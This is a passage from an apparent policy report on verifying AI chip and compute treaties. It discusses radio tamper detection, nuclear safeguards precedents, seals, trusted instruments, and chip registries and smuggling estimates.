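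For the next ten days, the robot inserted a 1-millimetre needle 40 millimetres deep at 117 positions, while the load alternated between idle and full about every three hours. With laboratory equipment, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 positions with no false alarms. With radio chips that cost less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108.

The researchers set the alarm threshold just above every undisturbed measurement in the experiment, which guaranteed that there would be no false alarms. A threshold fixed beforehand might have produced some. Of the 170 holes in the lid through which a needle could enter, the 117 used were also the favourable ones, since most of the others were in a part of the server that the antennas covered poorly. Detection was also weak close to the walls, which probably includes the underside of the main circuit board. More antennas could cover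 some of these areas.

Staat and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew how the system worked. They suggest that such an attacker could, for instance, use a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, which would disturb the radio waves much less. Opening the lid had a far larger effect than any needle. The system would therefore probably detect someone adding a GPU to a protected server, because a GPU is a much bigger change than a needle and adding one would normally mean opening the case.

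In 2025, researchers in Bochum tested a version of the system with a reconfigurable surface, a panel that can change how it reflects radio waves. The panel plays a similar role to the mirrors in the container. The researchers wanted to fix three weaknesses of the original system: an attacker might manipulate the radio signal, noise from the surroundings made the system less reliable, and it needed a wide band of frequencies, which radio regulations may not allow.

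### From a container to a data hall

Tobisch and colleagues name data centres as a possible use of their method but did not test it in one. Their test container held empty drums and no machinery other than their own apparatus, and they designed the method for a storage bunker that people rarely enter.

Even if the method worked perfectly in a data hall, it would show only that nothing had changed since the verifier's visit. Suppose the operator had hidden 32 servers with 256 undeclared GPUs behind a false wall before the verifier arrived. The verifier would have recorded the room's responses with those servers already in it, so later responses would match unless the operator removed them.

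The verifier has to search the room in a baseline inspection, because they cannot work out from the radio signal what the room contains. Doing so would require calculating how a known set of objects scatters the waves. The method's security depends on nobody being able to do that calculation, since an operator who could do it could fake a response. After the search, radio measurements can detect whether the room's contents have changed.

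Closed metal cases block most radio waves, so antennas in the hall would register the outside of a server but little of what is inside. The container experiment had a similar limit, since the team moved and removed drums but did not change their contents. An operator who wanted to add GPUs to existing servers would still have to send someone into the hall, and frequent checks would probably detect that person at work.

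This protection disappears if people are allowed into the hall. A technician is about as large as a server, so a threshold loose enough to avoid flagging the technician would probably miss a new server too. The verifier could wait until the hall is empty to take measurements, but by then the technician may have moved a cable or a cabinet door. In the container, shifting a drum by less than a centimetre affected the measurements as much as removing it.

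Running equipment would add noise. The fans inside servers might matter less than they did for Staat and colleagues, whose antennas were in the same case as the fans, but a hall also has cooling machinery, loose cables and changes in temperature. Many halls have concrete walls, which reflect radio waves less well than steel and let in more interference. But a verifier looking for 32 extra servers could accept a much less sensitive system, because it doesn't need to detect a movement of 1 millimetre. None of these experiments shows whether any detection threshold would work in practice.

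Repairs are probably the biggest obstacle. If each of the operator's 128 servers needed hands-on work once every two years, someone would enter the hall more than once a week, and each visit would make the old list of responses useless. Measuring enough new responses to ask one question a minute for a week would take only 67 minutes, but an inspector would have to be there to do it and to check what the technician had brought in. An inspector who came every week could simply look for new servers. Updating the reference automatically would avoid the inspector's visits, but it might let the operator change the room in steps too small to raise an alarm. Staat and colleagues consider updates as a way to deal with ageing equipment, but warn that they could enable new attacks.

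The method seems better suited to rooms that nobody needs to enter. An operator with spare GPUs in a storeroom could show that they were still there and switched off, much as a state would with its warheads. An empty room next to the data hall may suit the method even better, because an inspector can confirm within a few minutes that the room is empty, and radio measurements could then show that it stays empty. Lining the room with metal would bring it closer to the experiment's conditions. A conventional seal on the door would be cheaper, but the verifier would have to return to examine it, and it would not reveal an entry through the wall.

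Radio could also protect servers individually, which would let technicians walk around the hall freely. As an additional measure against undeclared clusters, Baker and colleagues propose tamper-proof enclosures around whole AI servers, with a lock that disables any server that breaks the rules or lacks a licence. As with licensed chips, the lock would restrict only hardware built with it. Staat and colleagues' experiment is evidence that radio can detect tampering in an enclosure of that size, at least for ten days and against an unsophisticated attacker. Under a treaty, though, the likely attacker is the server's owner, who can study the system indefinitely and may have several identical servers to practise on.

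## What nuclear inspections show about undeclared sites, seals and sensors

Radio measurements can show that a sealed room has not changed, but inspectors must first know the room exists and search it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more experience of this problem than any other organisation. It inspects nuclear sites in most of the world's countries, and since 1991 it has also tried to establish that those countries have no undeclared nuclear material.

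The IAEA calls its inspections *safeguards*. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state that has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors check it.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

Inspectors distinguish between the correctness and the completeness of a declaration. As Rockwood explains in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, a declaration is *correct* if the state has not diverted any of the material it declared, and *complete* if the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. For GPUs, correctness concerns the chips on the operator's list L, and completeness means that every chip in scope is on that list.

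Rockwood, who worked in the IAEA's legal office from 1985 to 2013, argues that the agreements covered both properties from the start. The committee that negotiated the standard text in 1970 and 1971 rejected a proposal to limit inspections to the material a state had reported. In practice, inspectors spent the next twenty years checking one declared facility at a time. They looked for secret production at declared research reactors, but not for undeclared material elsewhere in the country. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995) attributes this to practical rather than legal reasons, and acknowledges that it is harder to give assurance about undeclared activities than to verify declared material.

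### Iraq

The weakness of this approach became obvious in 1991, when inspectors discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, even though the country had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad where the IAEA regularly checked declared reactor fuel. Inspectors could confirm that the fuel was in place without learning what was happening in neighbouring buildings.

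Iraq is also the best-known case in which inspectors correctly concluded that something was absent. In 2003, the IAEA told the United Nations Security Council that it could not prove a negative, even with the extra powers the Council had given it. But its inspectors had searched for signs that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and found none, so the IAEA could conclude with high confidence, and correctly, as Rockwood notes, that Iraq had not restarted it.

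A search can provide evidence of absence because a hidden programme might have left something to find. Suppose the odds that a state has such a programme are 1 to 4, and that a search would detect an existing programme 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the odds fall to 1 to 40. A search that would succeed only half the time lowers them to 1 to 8. In the earlier example of operators with silent GPUs, a successful attestation left the odds at 1 to 4. The 90% is hard to estimate because nobody has a list of the programmes that past searches missed.

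### South Africa

South Africa signed its safeguards agreement in September 1991, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that the country's declaration was complete. *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1992) reports that a team of senior safeguards staff met South African officials five times between December 1991 and August 1992, including three times in South Africa. The authorities let the team visit every place it asked to see, including a military site in the Kalahari Desert that the IAEA had identified from its own information.

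The team also tried to reconstruct fifteen years of uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons. An enrichment plant separates it into a small amount of product with more uranium-235 and a large amount of depleted uranium with less. The uranium-235 that went in should equal the uranium-235 that came out:

F·x_F = P·x_P + T·x_T

F, P and T are the masses of feed, product and depleted uranium, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that material. If a plant had secretly made extra product, the declared quantities would not balance.

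The uranium accounts did not balance at either of South Africa's two enrichment plants. The inspection team thought poor measurement might explain this. The plants had carefully measured their valuable enriched uranium, but the older one had no formal programme for checking its measurements of depleted uranium, which managers regarded as nearly worthless.

Small errors in those measurements matter because there is so much depleted uranium. For example, a plant that takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium might produce 99.5 tonnes of depleted uranium. If its records list the uranium-235 content as 0.300% when it is really 0.275%, the balance is off by about 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats that amount, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb.

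The team therefore compared the accounts with other records, including the older plant's electricity consumption since 1980. These records agreed with each other and with the declared production. The team was lucky to have them, since some went back to the mid-1970s and safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years. The one gap was the shipping documents, which South Africa withheld to protect the identity of its foreign uranium suppliers.

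In September 1992, the IAEA reported that the team had found "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. Six months later, President de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built nuclear weapons. *South Africa* (2023), an archived summary from the time, gives the number as six and records the government's claim that it had already destroyed all the components, drawings and software.

The IAEA's 1992 report does not mention these weapons. Its conclusion about the inventory could still be right, because South Africa had given up its weapons before it joined the treaty and could declare the uranium from them as ordinary stock. The conclusion covered the material that existed in 1991, not what South Africa had done with it earlier. Similarly, a complete list of an operator's GPUs would not show which models the operator had trained on them the year before.

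### North Korea

In North Korea, evidence from a declared site raised suspicions of undeclared material. After the country submitted its first declaration in 1992, inspectors took samples where it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should match in composition, but the samples did not, which suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared.

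Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, reported the anomaly to its Board of Governors in February 1993. According to Rockwood, the Board decided that access to further information and locations was "essential and urgent". North Korea refused access and announced the following month that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors had shown that North Korea's declaration was unreliable and knew which places they needed to see, but they had not established how much plutonium it had.

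### The Additional Protocol and the 75 states

After these cases, the IAEA began to assess each country as a whole. It also asked for more legal powers, and in May 1997 its Board approved a model Additional Protocol for states to sign. Under the original agreements, the main way to reach an undeclared site was a special inspection, which North Korea had refused. The Additional Protocol gives inspectors routine access to more places. It also requires states to report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment.

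Some governments have argued that the IAEA may follow up signs of undeclared activity but has no right to look for them. Rockwood replies that inspectors who don't look are unlikely to find anything. Blix made the same point in 1995 with the joke about a man who searches for his lost key under a street lamp because it is easier to see there.

If the IAEA is satisfied that a state's declaration is both correct and complete, it draws what it calls the *broader conclusion*, that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. It reviews this every year. For 2025, it drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). It was still evaluating another 63 that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. The IAEA has published a full breakdown for 2024, when the number was also 75:

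| Type of state | Number | What the IAEA concluded for 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both agreements, evaluation finished | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Both agreements, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | The particular items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
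| The five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or properly left safeguards |
| States with an outdated protocol for small quantities | 15 | No conclusion |

For 92 states, the IAEA was satisfied about declared material but could not conclude that there was no undeclared material. The fifteen states in the bottom row had said they had little or no nuclear material. Their old protocol suspends both their duty to submit an initial report and the IAEA's right to verify, so the agency has no sound basis for a conclusion about them, even though they probably have nothing to hide.

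The IAEA bases its broader conclusion on everything it knows about a country. The conclusion is a judgement that none of this evidence points to undeclared material. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives worldwide totals for 2025: nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 2,800 satellite images and more than 24,000 seals. Blix told the Board that no system of safeguards, however extensive, could give absolute assurance.

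The IAEA can also be unable to draw the broader conclusion for a state that has done nothing wrong. It could not draw it for Ukraine for 2025 because the war has kept inspectors from verifying some of the country's declared material, although the agency found no sign that Ukraine was misusing material.

### Seals

The IAEA can't keep an inspector beside every container of uranium. Instead, an inspector measures the contents once, closes the container with a seal that reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it, and examines the seal on the next visit. If the seal is intact and genuine, the earlier measurement should still hold. A seal on a server cabinet or storeroom could be used in the same way to check whether an earlier count of GPUs still holds.

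People can often open and reclose a seal without leaving visible signs. In the 1990s, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested 94 kinds of seal, many of them in wide use, and learned to defeat them all with quick, cheap, low-tech methods. More expensive seals were not reliably more secure, but the team thought that small changes to the seals or to how people used them would considerably improve many of them.

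An intact seal still has some value despite these results. The testers had seals to practise on, and an attacker in the field might also have to avoid a camera or an inspector who arrives early. But the prover in a treaty is a government or large company that could practise just as much on its own premises. If a seal and a camera each miss 20% of intrusions independently, together they miss only 4%. But if a single trick defeats both, for instance because the operator supplies the camera's power and knows when it is off, together they could miss close to 20%.

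Seals also depend on inspectors being able to return to check them. The IAEA had measured Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium before Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A year later, it still could not verify 440 kilograms of that stock (IAEA, 2026). The agency also could not give the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile (Dawn, *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities*, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that when inspectors returned they would first check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). By October, the agency had reported Iran to the Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

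Iran had declared this uranium and inspectors had counted it, so the original inspection was not at fault. A verifier who lost access to a data centre for a year would likewise have only an old count of its GPUs, which are much easier to move than uranium.

### Instruments that both sides have to trust

Cameras and other sensors can monitor a site between visits, but they create a conflict over who controls them. The inspector worries that the host will falsify the readings, and the host worries that the instrument will send out secrets.

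Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on this problem for a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Each country would have allowed the other to install seismometers on its territory to detect underground explosions. Encrypting the data would have prevented the host from forging it, but also from seeing what the instruments were sending. Simmons instead left the data readable and added a short authentication code computed with a secret key. The host could read every measurement but could not alter one without invalidating its code.

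Authentication codes look like random numbers, however, so they might contain hidden messages. Simmons showed that this was a real danger and called the hidden route a *subliminal channel*. If a sensor is supposed to report only that a missile silo is occupied, ten hidden bits are enough to identify that silo among 1,000. A monitoring device in a data centre might leak parts of a model's weights in the same way, though at ten bits a message this would be extremely slow.

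The code also shows only that the data came from the instrument, not that the instrument was measuring the right thing. A seismometer at the bottom of a borehole has some protection, because it will record the vibrations if anyone digs towards it. But a camera in a data hall could send authentic pictures of a screen that someone had placed in front of it.

The conflict is sharper for nuclear warheads, because measuring a warhead's radiation could reveal its secret design. The usual proposal is therefore an *information barrier*, a device that analyses the measurement internally and displays only a pass or a fail. Philippe, Barak and Glaser's *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* describes two assurances that such a device needs. *Certification* assures the host that the device cannot leak secrets, and *authentication* assures the inspector that its results are genuine. Most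 projects have concluded that the host would supply the device, which makes certification fairly easy and authentication extremely difficult.

Philippe and colleagues suggest that the inspector could supply it instead:

1. The inspector brings a device that can display only a pass or a fail.
2. The host takes custody of it and measures the warhead while the inspector watches.
3. The host records the result in a form it cannot change later, but does not yet reveal it.
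4. The host keeps the device for good and can take it apart to look for hidden functions.
5. Once the host is satisfied, it reveals the result.

The main remaining risk for the host is that the pass or fail result secretly reveals something else about the warhead. This approach might suit a single inspection of a data hall, but it is less suitable for continuous monitoring because the host would have to release results before taking the device apart.

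Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built a prototype information barrier from very old parts so that both sides of a warhead inspection could trust it. After almost thirty years of research, they write, no information barrier had won wide acceptance, because neither side could be sure what might be hidden in modern electronics. Their prototype runs on an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip, and enthusiasts have mapped its entire circuit from photographs. Its designers, working in the 1970s, are also very unlikely to have added a secret switch to defeat a warhead inspection that nobody had yet planned.

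The device compares an item's gamma radiation with a template, a measurement from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. It records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 12 bins and computes

χ² = Σ (M_i − T_i)² / T_i

where M_i is the count in bin i for the item and T_i is the count for the template. A large total means that the two differ. For instance, if the template has 20,000 counts in a bin and the item has 20,600, that bin adds 18 to the total. Chance variation would normally add only about 2. At 2,000 counts a second, a measurement takes a little over two minutes.

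The prototype detected subtle differences between radiation sources and gave nearly the same readings as a modern detector, but Kütt and Glaser tested it on small laboratory sources, not warheads. They also had to design two new circuit boards for it, so both parties would still have to check some modern parts.

Old processors could probably handle slow signals in a data centre, such as readings from a door sensor or power meter, but they could not inspect network traffic. The 6502, for example, runs at about a million cycles a second, so a 400-gigabit-per-second link would deliver 400,000 bits in each cycle.

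### Proofs about the warheads that a state presents

Another way to avoid the conflict is never to record the secret measurement. In a physical zero-knowledge test that Philippe and colleagues describe, a host who wants to show that two objects are identical exposes two films in advance with the negative image of the first object and seals them in envelopes. The inspector randomly assigns an envelope to each object, and the parties then pass X-rays or neutrons through each object onto its film. If an object matches the negative, the two images cancel and leave a uniform grey, which reveals nothing about the design. Otherwise, part of an image remains.

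A cheating host could prepare a special negative that matches a fake warhead, but this would work only if the inspector's random choice paired that negative with the fake. If the host presents 25 warheads for comparison with a genuine one, and one of the 25 is fake, that pairing happens about 4% of the time. The inspector therefore has about a 96% chance of catching the host.

Fisch and colleagues analyse a version with neutron detectors, in which the host adds a random count to each detector beforehand. They improved on the earlier balls-and-bins protocol, which leaked a little information because the inspector could infer something about the secret number from an unusually high or low total. In the new version, the host picks a random number r and prepares two pairs of bins, one with r balls in each bin and one with r + N, where N is larger than the secret number can be. The host keeps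 whichever pair will give a total between N and 2N. If N is 1,000, r is 450 and the secret number is 300, the first pair would give 750, so the host uses the second and the inspector counts 1,750. Every total in the range is equally likely whatever the secret number is, so the inspector learns nothing about it from the count.

The test covers only the warheads that the host presents. A state that wanted to keep one of its 25 warheads would do better to declare only 24 and pass every time than to present a fake and face a 96% chance of detection. Fisch and colleagues note that the prover's advantage in a physical proof comes from controlling access to the object, not from secret knowledge. The state uses that control when it leaves a warhead off the list.

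Negotiators have avoided this problem partly by counting larger objects. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, relied on counting missiles and other delivery vehicles, which are big and easy to identify. It expired in February 2026. Philippe and colleagues warn that counting delivery vehicles will not be enough for a treaty covering all warheads, including those in storage.

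### Differences between uranium and chips

The nuclear record is partly encouraging, but nuclear inspectors have an advantage that GPU inspectors would lack. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and handling them leaves tiny particles behind. In 2019 and 2020, IAEA inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran. Grossi said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that Iran had tried to clean the sites. The agency concluded that all three had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, so the evidence had survived for well over a decade.

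A room that held 256 GPUs until last week would contain no comparable traces. An inspector might notice empty racks, or more power and cooling than the remaining equipment needs, but swabbing the floor would not show that GPUs had been there. An unplugged GPU in a closed crate also emits no radiation that would distinguish it from other electronics. A search for GPUs would therefore be less likely to succeed than a search for nuclear material with the same access. In the calculation for Iraq, the chance of success would be below 90%, so finding nothing would lower the odds of a hidden stock by less.

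Running GPUs use a lot of electricity, and the South African case suggests that old electricity bills could help inspectors find undeclared ones. If 256 undeclared GPUs shared a supply with 1,024 declared ones and ran at the same load, they would raise the GPUs' electricity consumption by a quarter. But the bills would not reveal GPUs in storage, or GPUs in a separate building whose bills the inspector has not seen.

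Chips are easier to count than uranium. Inspectors in South Africa had to estimate quantities of uranium from imperfect measurements, whereas GPUs are separate objects with their own serial numbers and keys. If a factory made 1,280 GPUs and inspectors can find only 1,024, exactly 256 are missing. But to calculate this, the verifier needs a trustworthy record of how many chips the factory made and where they went.

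## Counting chips from the factory to find the missing ones

A chip's failure to respond is evidence only if the verifier already knows the chip exists. A known chip that stops responding has broken down, lost its connection or been moved somewhere it should not be. A verifier with a list of every chip ever made could therefore look for undeclared GPUs by checking which listed chips no longer respond.

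### Detecting a missing device

Collective attestation already has a method for this. Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, in *DARPA*, extended the SEDA scheme in 2016 to networks where an attacker can steal a device, extract its keys and put it back. The name stands for Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks. Taking a chip apart usually keeps the device offline for several hours to several weeks, so the other devices watch for absences:

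1. Before deployment, every device receives a list of all the devices in the network and their public keys.
2. At regular intervals, each device broadcasts a *heartbeat*, a signed message with the time on it. Its neighbours pass the heartbeat on until every device has it.
3. Each device logs the heartbeats that arrive in time.
4. At the next attestation, the verifier collects the logs and looks for gaps.

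Suppose heartbeats go out every ten minutes, the devices' clocks differ by at most one second, and a message takes at most 13 seconds to cross the network. The longest a device can be away without missing a heartbeat is

600 + (2 × 1) + 13 = 615 seconds

An attacker who needs hours will therefore leave a gap in the logs. An attacker who captures all but one device still fails, because the remaining device's log records that the others were away. Malware could hide the gap by tampering with the clocks, so Ibrahim and colleagues also require a clock that no software can change.

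In a more compact version, each device keeps a single bit, which starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 if any heartbeat is missing. When the verifier sends a nonce, each device uses its own secret key to compute a code from the nonce and this bit. The devices then combine their codes into one value. The verifier uses its own list of keys to compute what that value should be if every bit is still 1, so the two values won't match if any device sends nothing or has changed its bit to 0.

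Breakdowns and lost messages also cause mismatches, and Ibrahim and colleagues accept these false alarms. Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues (2024) surveyed 40 protocols in *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* and found that protocols differ in how they handle a device that does not answer. Some treat it as compromised, while others record it separately as unresponsive.

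All of this depends on the list including every device. If the owner adds a device that is not on it, every log is still complete and the verifier sees nothing wrong.

### The inventory balance

For AI chips, the list would be a *registry* of all chips made, with their identities and owners. The factory would enter each chip as it left the production line, and the registry would record the new owner after each sale. Each chip would then have to answer a challenge periodically until someone recorded its destruction.

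*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. The chip supply chain is narrow and easier to watch.

Suppose the registry's factories have made 1,000,000 chips. Of these, 970,000 answer and inspectors have verified the destruction of 20,000. The rest are unexplained:

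1,000,000 − 970,000 − 20,000 = 10,000

If all the counts are right, at most 10,000 of these chips are in secret use. This upper bound comes from the factories' count, and no exchange of messages with the operators could have provided it.

Now suppose the production count could be wrong by 1% in either direction. The factories made between 990,000 and 1,010,000 chips, so between 0 and 20,000 are missing, rather than exactly 10,000. At 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation, 20,000 chips would reach the "strict threshold" of 10^24 operations in about 35 hours. A more careful count of the chips that answer would not help, because the error is in the production count. To limit the uncertainty to 100 chips in either direction, the verifier would need a production count accurate to 0.01%.

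Some chips will also fail to respond because they are offline for repairs. If chips are offline 1% of the time, about 10,000 out of a million will be unreachable at any moment. The registry would have to give each chip some time to respond, perhaps a month, before counting it as missing.

A factory that gives every chip a serial number might well count its output with an error of only 0.01%, but outsiders' figures are much rougher. Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA's output from the company's revenue and the reported prices of its products, then compares the result with NVIDIA's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its worldwide total by about 5%. It had not subtracted Oracle's chips from the category for other owners, which added about a million H100s' worth of computing power.

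### A company with 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for

The figures for Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, give a real example of such a balance. According to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the company imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. NVIDIA catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at its sites. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports.

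The difference does not show where the GPUs are, and Epoch AI allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none of them. US authorities are investigating whether the company sent chips to China in breach of export controls, according to the Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). In 2025, US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and questioned an executive, but Singapore did not find enough evidence to bring charges. Singapore's prime minister has said the chips never entered the country and went to other countries.

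An unexplained gap also helps little if nobody investigates it. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports allegations that leaders of the US Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls, held back smuggling investigations.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. No registry records how many have arrived anyway, so researchers have to estimate the number from publicly known cases.

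Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The estimate combines two methods.

One method follows chips out of the legitimate supply chain. Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduces this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second correction is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found between 10% and 80% of the smuggling. If every allegation were true, the total would be equivalent to about 350,000 H100s at 80% detection and 2.8 million at 10%.

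The other method starts from the black market in China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This method gives a median estimate of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, gives a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's model of the black market also follows CNAS.

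Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, with a range of a little over 1% to about 7%. A registry with a 1% error would probably have shown that something was wrong, but one with a 5% error, like the mistake Epoch AI corrected in April, might not have.

Comparing two sets of records can reveal a gap without a registry. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The comparison worked because Chinese customs recorded the imports. Selling the chips is legal within China, so importers there had less reason to hide them than they would under a treaty China had signed.

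### Factories outside the registry

For the inventory balance to limit the number of undeclared chips, five things have to be true:

- The registry covers every factory that can make suitable chips.
- The factories report honestly how many they make.
- Someone verifies that chips recorded as destroyed really were.
- Nobody can copy a chip's identity.
- Chips left off the list, because they are too old or too weak, are harmless.

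NVIDIA's records alone would not meet the condition about factories. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips have the computing power of 2 million H100s, three times Epoch AI's median estimate for all the AI computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

China also makes its own AI chips, notably Huawei's Ascend series. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of this comes from Chinese companies' chips and computing power rented abroad. A registry run by the United States and its allies would omit the Chinese chips unless China agreed to join. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which a few companies dominate chipmaking is ending,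 while the hardware needed to verify a treaty could take years to develop and deploy.

Even if China joined, a government could help a domestic company hide part of its output. In 2026, a reader raised the same objection to a working draft for a verification system based on network taps. The system needed at least chip tracking that both sides trusted, the reader commented, because otherwise a government and its companies could build data centres that the verifier knew nothing about. The designer agreed that this was a very important problem, but left it outside the design and suggested that the solutions were more political than technical.

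Inspectors can't count anything in a factory that refuses to admit them, but once they are inside, technical checks could help. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory as well as a processor, and the two often come from different companies. If a processor factory reports 1,000,000 chips but its memory suppliers delivered enough for 1,100,000, inspectors would have a reason to ask about the other 100,000. This check would be weaker if one government controlled all the suppliers.

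### Copied identities and scrapped chips

The registry counts identities, and a chip's identity is only as secure as its key. If an operator extracted the keys of the 10,000 missing chips and loaded them onto a few ordinary computers, 980,000 chips would appear to respond and the gap would disappear. The missing chips could then train a model in secret.

Heartbeats might catch someone extracting a key from a working GPU, because the GPU would have to go offline. They would not catch an extraction done before the GPU first joined a network, for instance in a warehouse between the factory and the customer. Ibrahim and colleagues also exclude attacks that can read a key from a running chip's power use or radio emissions without taking it offline.

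Destroyed chips create a different problem, because a crushed chip cannot sign anything. An inspector could have each chip answer a cryptographic challenge just before it is destroyed, but operators often scrap chips because they no longer work. For those chips, the inspector would have to rely on a printed serial number or the markings on the package. Labels are easy to change. The Associated Press reports that in 2025 US investigators broke up a smuggling ring that had allegedly replaced NVIDIA's labels on shipments with those of a fictitious company.

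If an operator sold half of the 20,000 chips recorded as destroyed, the balance would still show 10,000 unexplained chips when the true number was 20,000. Unlike an error in the production count, a false destruction record always makes the number of unexplained chips look too low.

### Chips that are too old or too weak to count

A registry that started today would begin with millions of chips already in use. The 7 million GPUs that NVIDIA had shipped by October 2025 went to buyers who had no duty to keep reporting the chips' locations. NVIDIA could supply the serial numbers, but someone would still have to find the chips. Fleet Intelligence would not help with the 4 million Hoppers, because it attests only newer GPUs.

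Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, so the stock of chips from 2025 will gradually matter less as it becomes a small share of the total. But if a treaty limits training to a fixed number of operations, breaking it with old chips would not get any harder, and better algorithms might make those operations more useful.

The registry also needs a threshold for how powerful a chip must be to be included. A balance in units of computing power would be more informative than a simple count, which treats all included chips alike even though their power differs greatly. By Epoch AI's conversion, 10,000 missing A100s, an NVIDIA model from 2020, would equal about 3,150 H100s. The same number of chips in the mix of models thought to be missing from Megaspeed would equal about 22,000 H100s.

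Counting only the most advanced chips would be risky. The Associated Press reports that the US Commerce Department has approved the sale of about 880,000 chips that it considers less advanced to Chinese buyers. They include NVIDIA's H200, which computes about as fast as an H100 and has more memory. If buyers purchase all the approved chips, these legal sales could supply more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

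### Location checks

NVIDIA has also built software to detect chips that respond from the wrong country. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes the original version as optional software for customers that uses the GPU's confidential computing features and measures communication delays. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* says it is about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation, which can usually identify a country but not a building.

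The timing works like the distance bounds described earlier. If a GPU replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 km away, so it cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network can also delay a signal. A copied key would defeat the check.

NVIDIA's new Fleet Intelligence requirement makes location checks compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. A smuggled GPU on a private network would not report its location, but NVIDIA could notice that it was missing by comparing the reports with its sales records. Those records would then serve as a partial registry for this group of customers.

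### US law in December 2026

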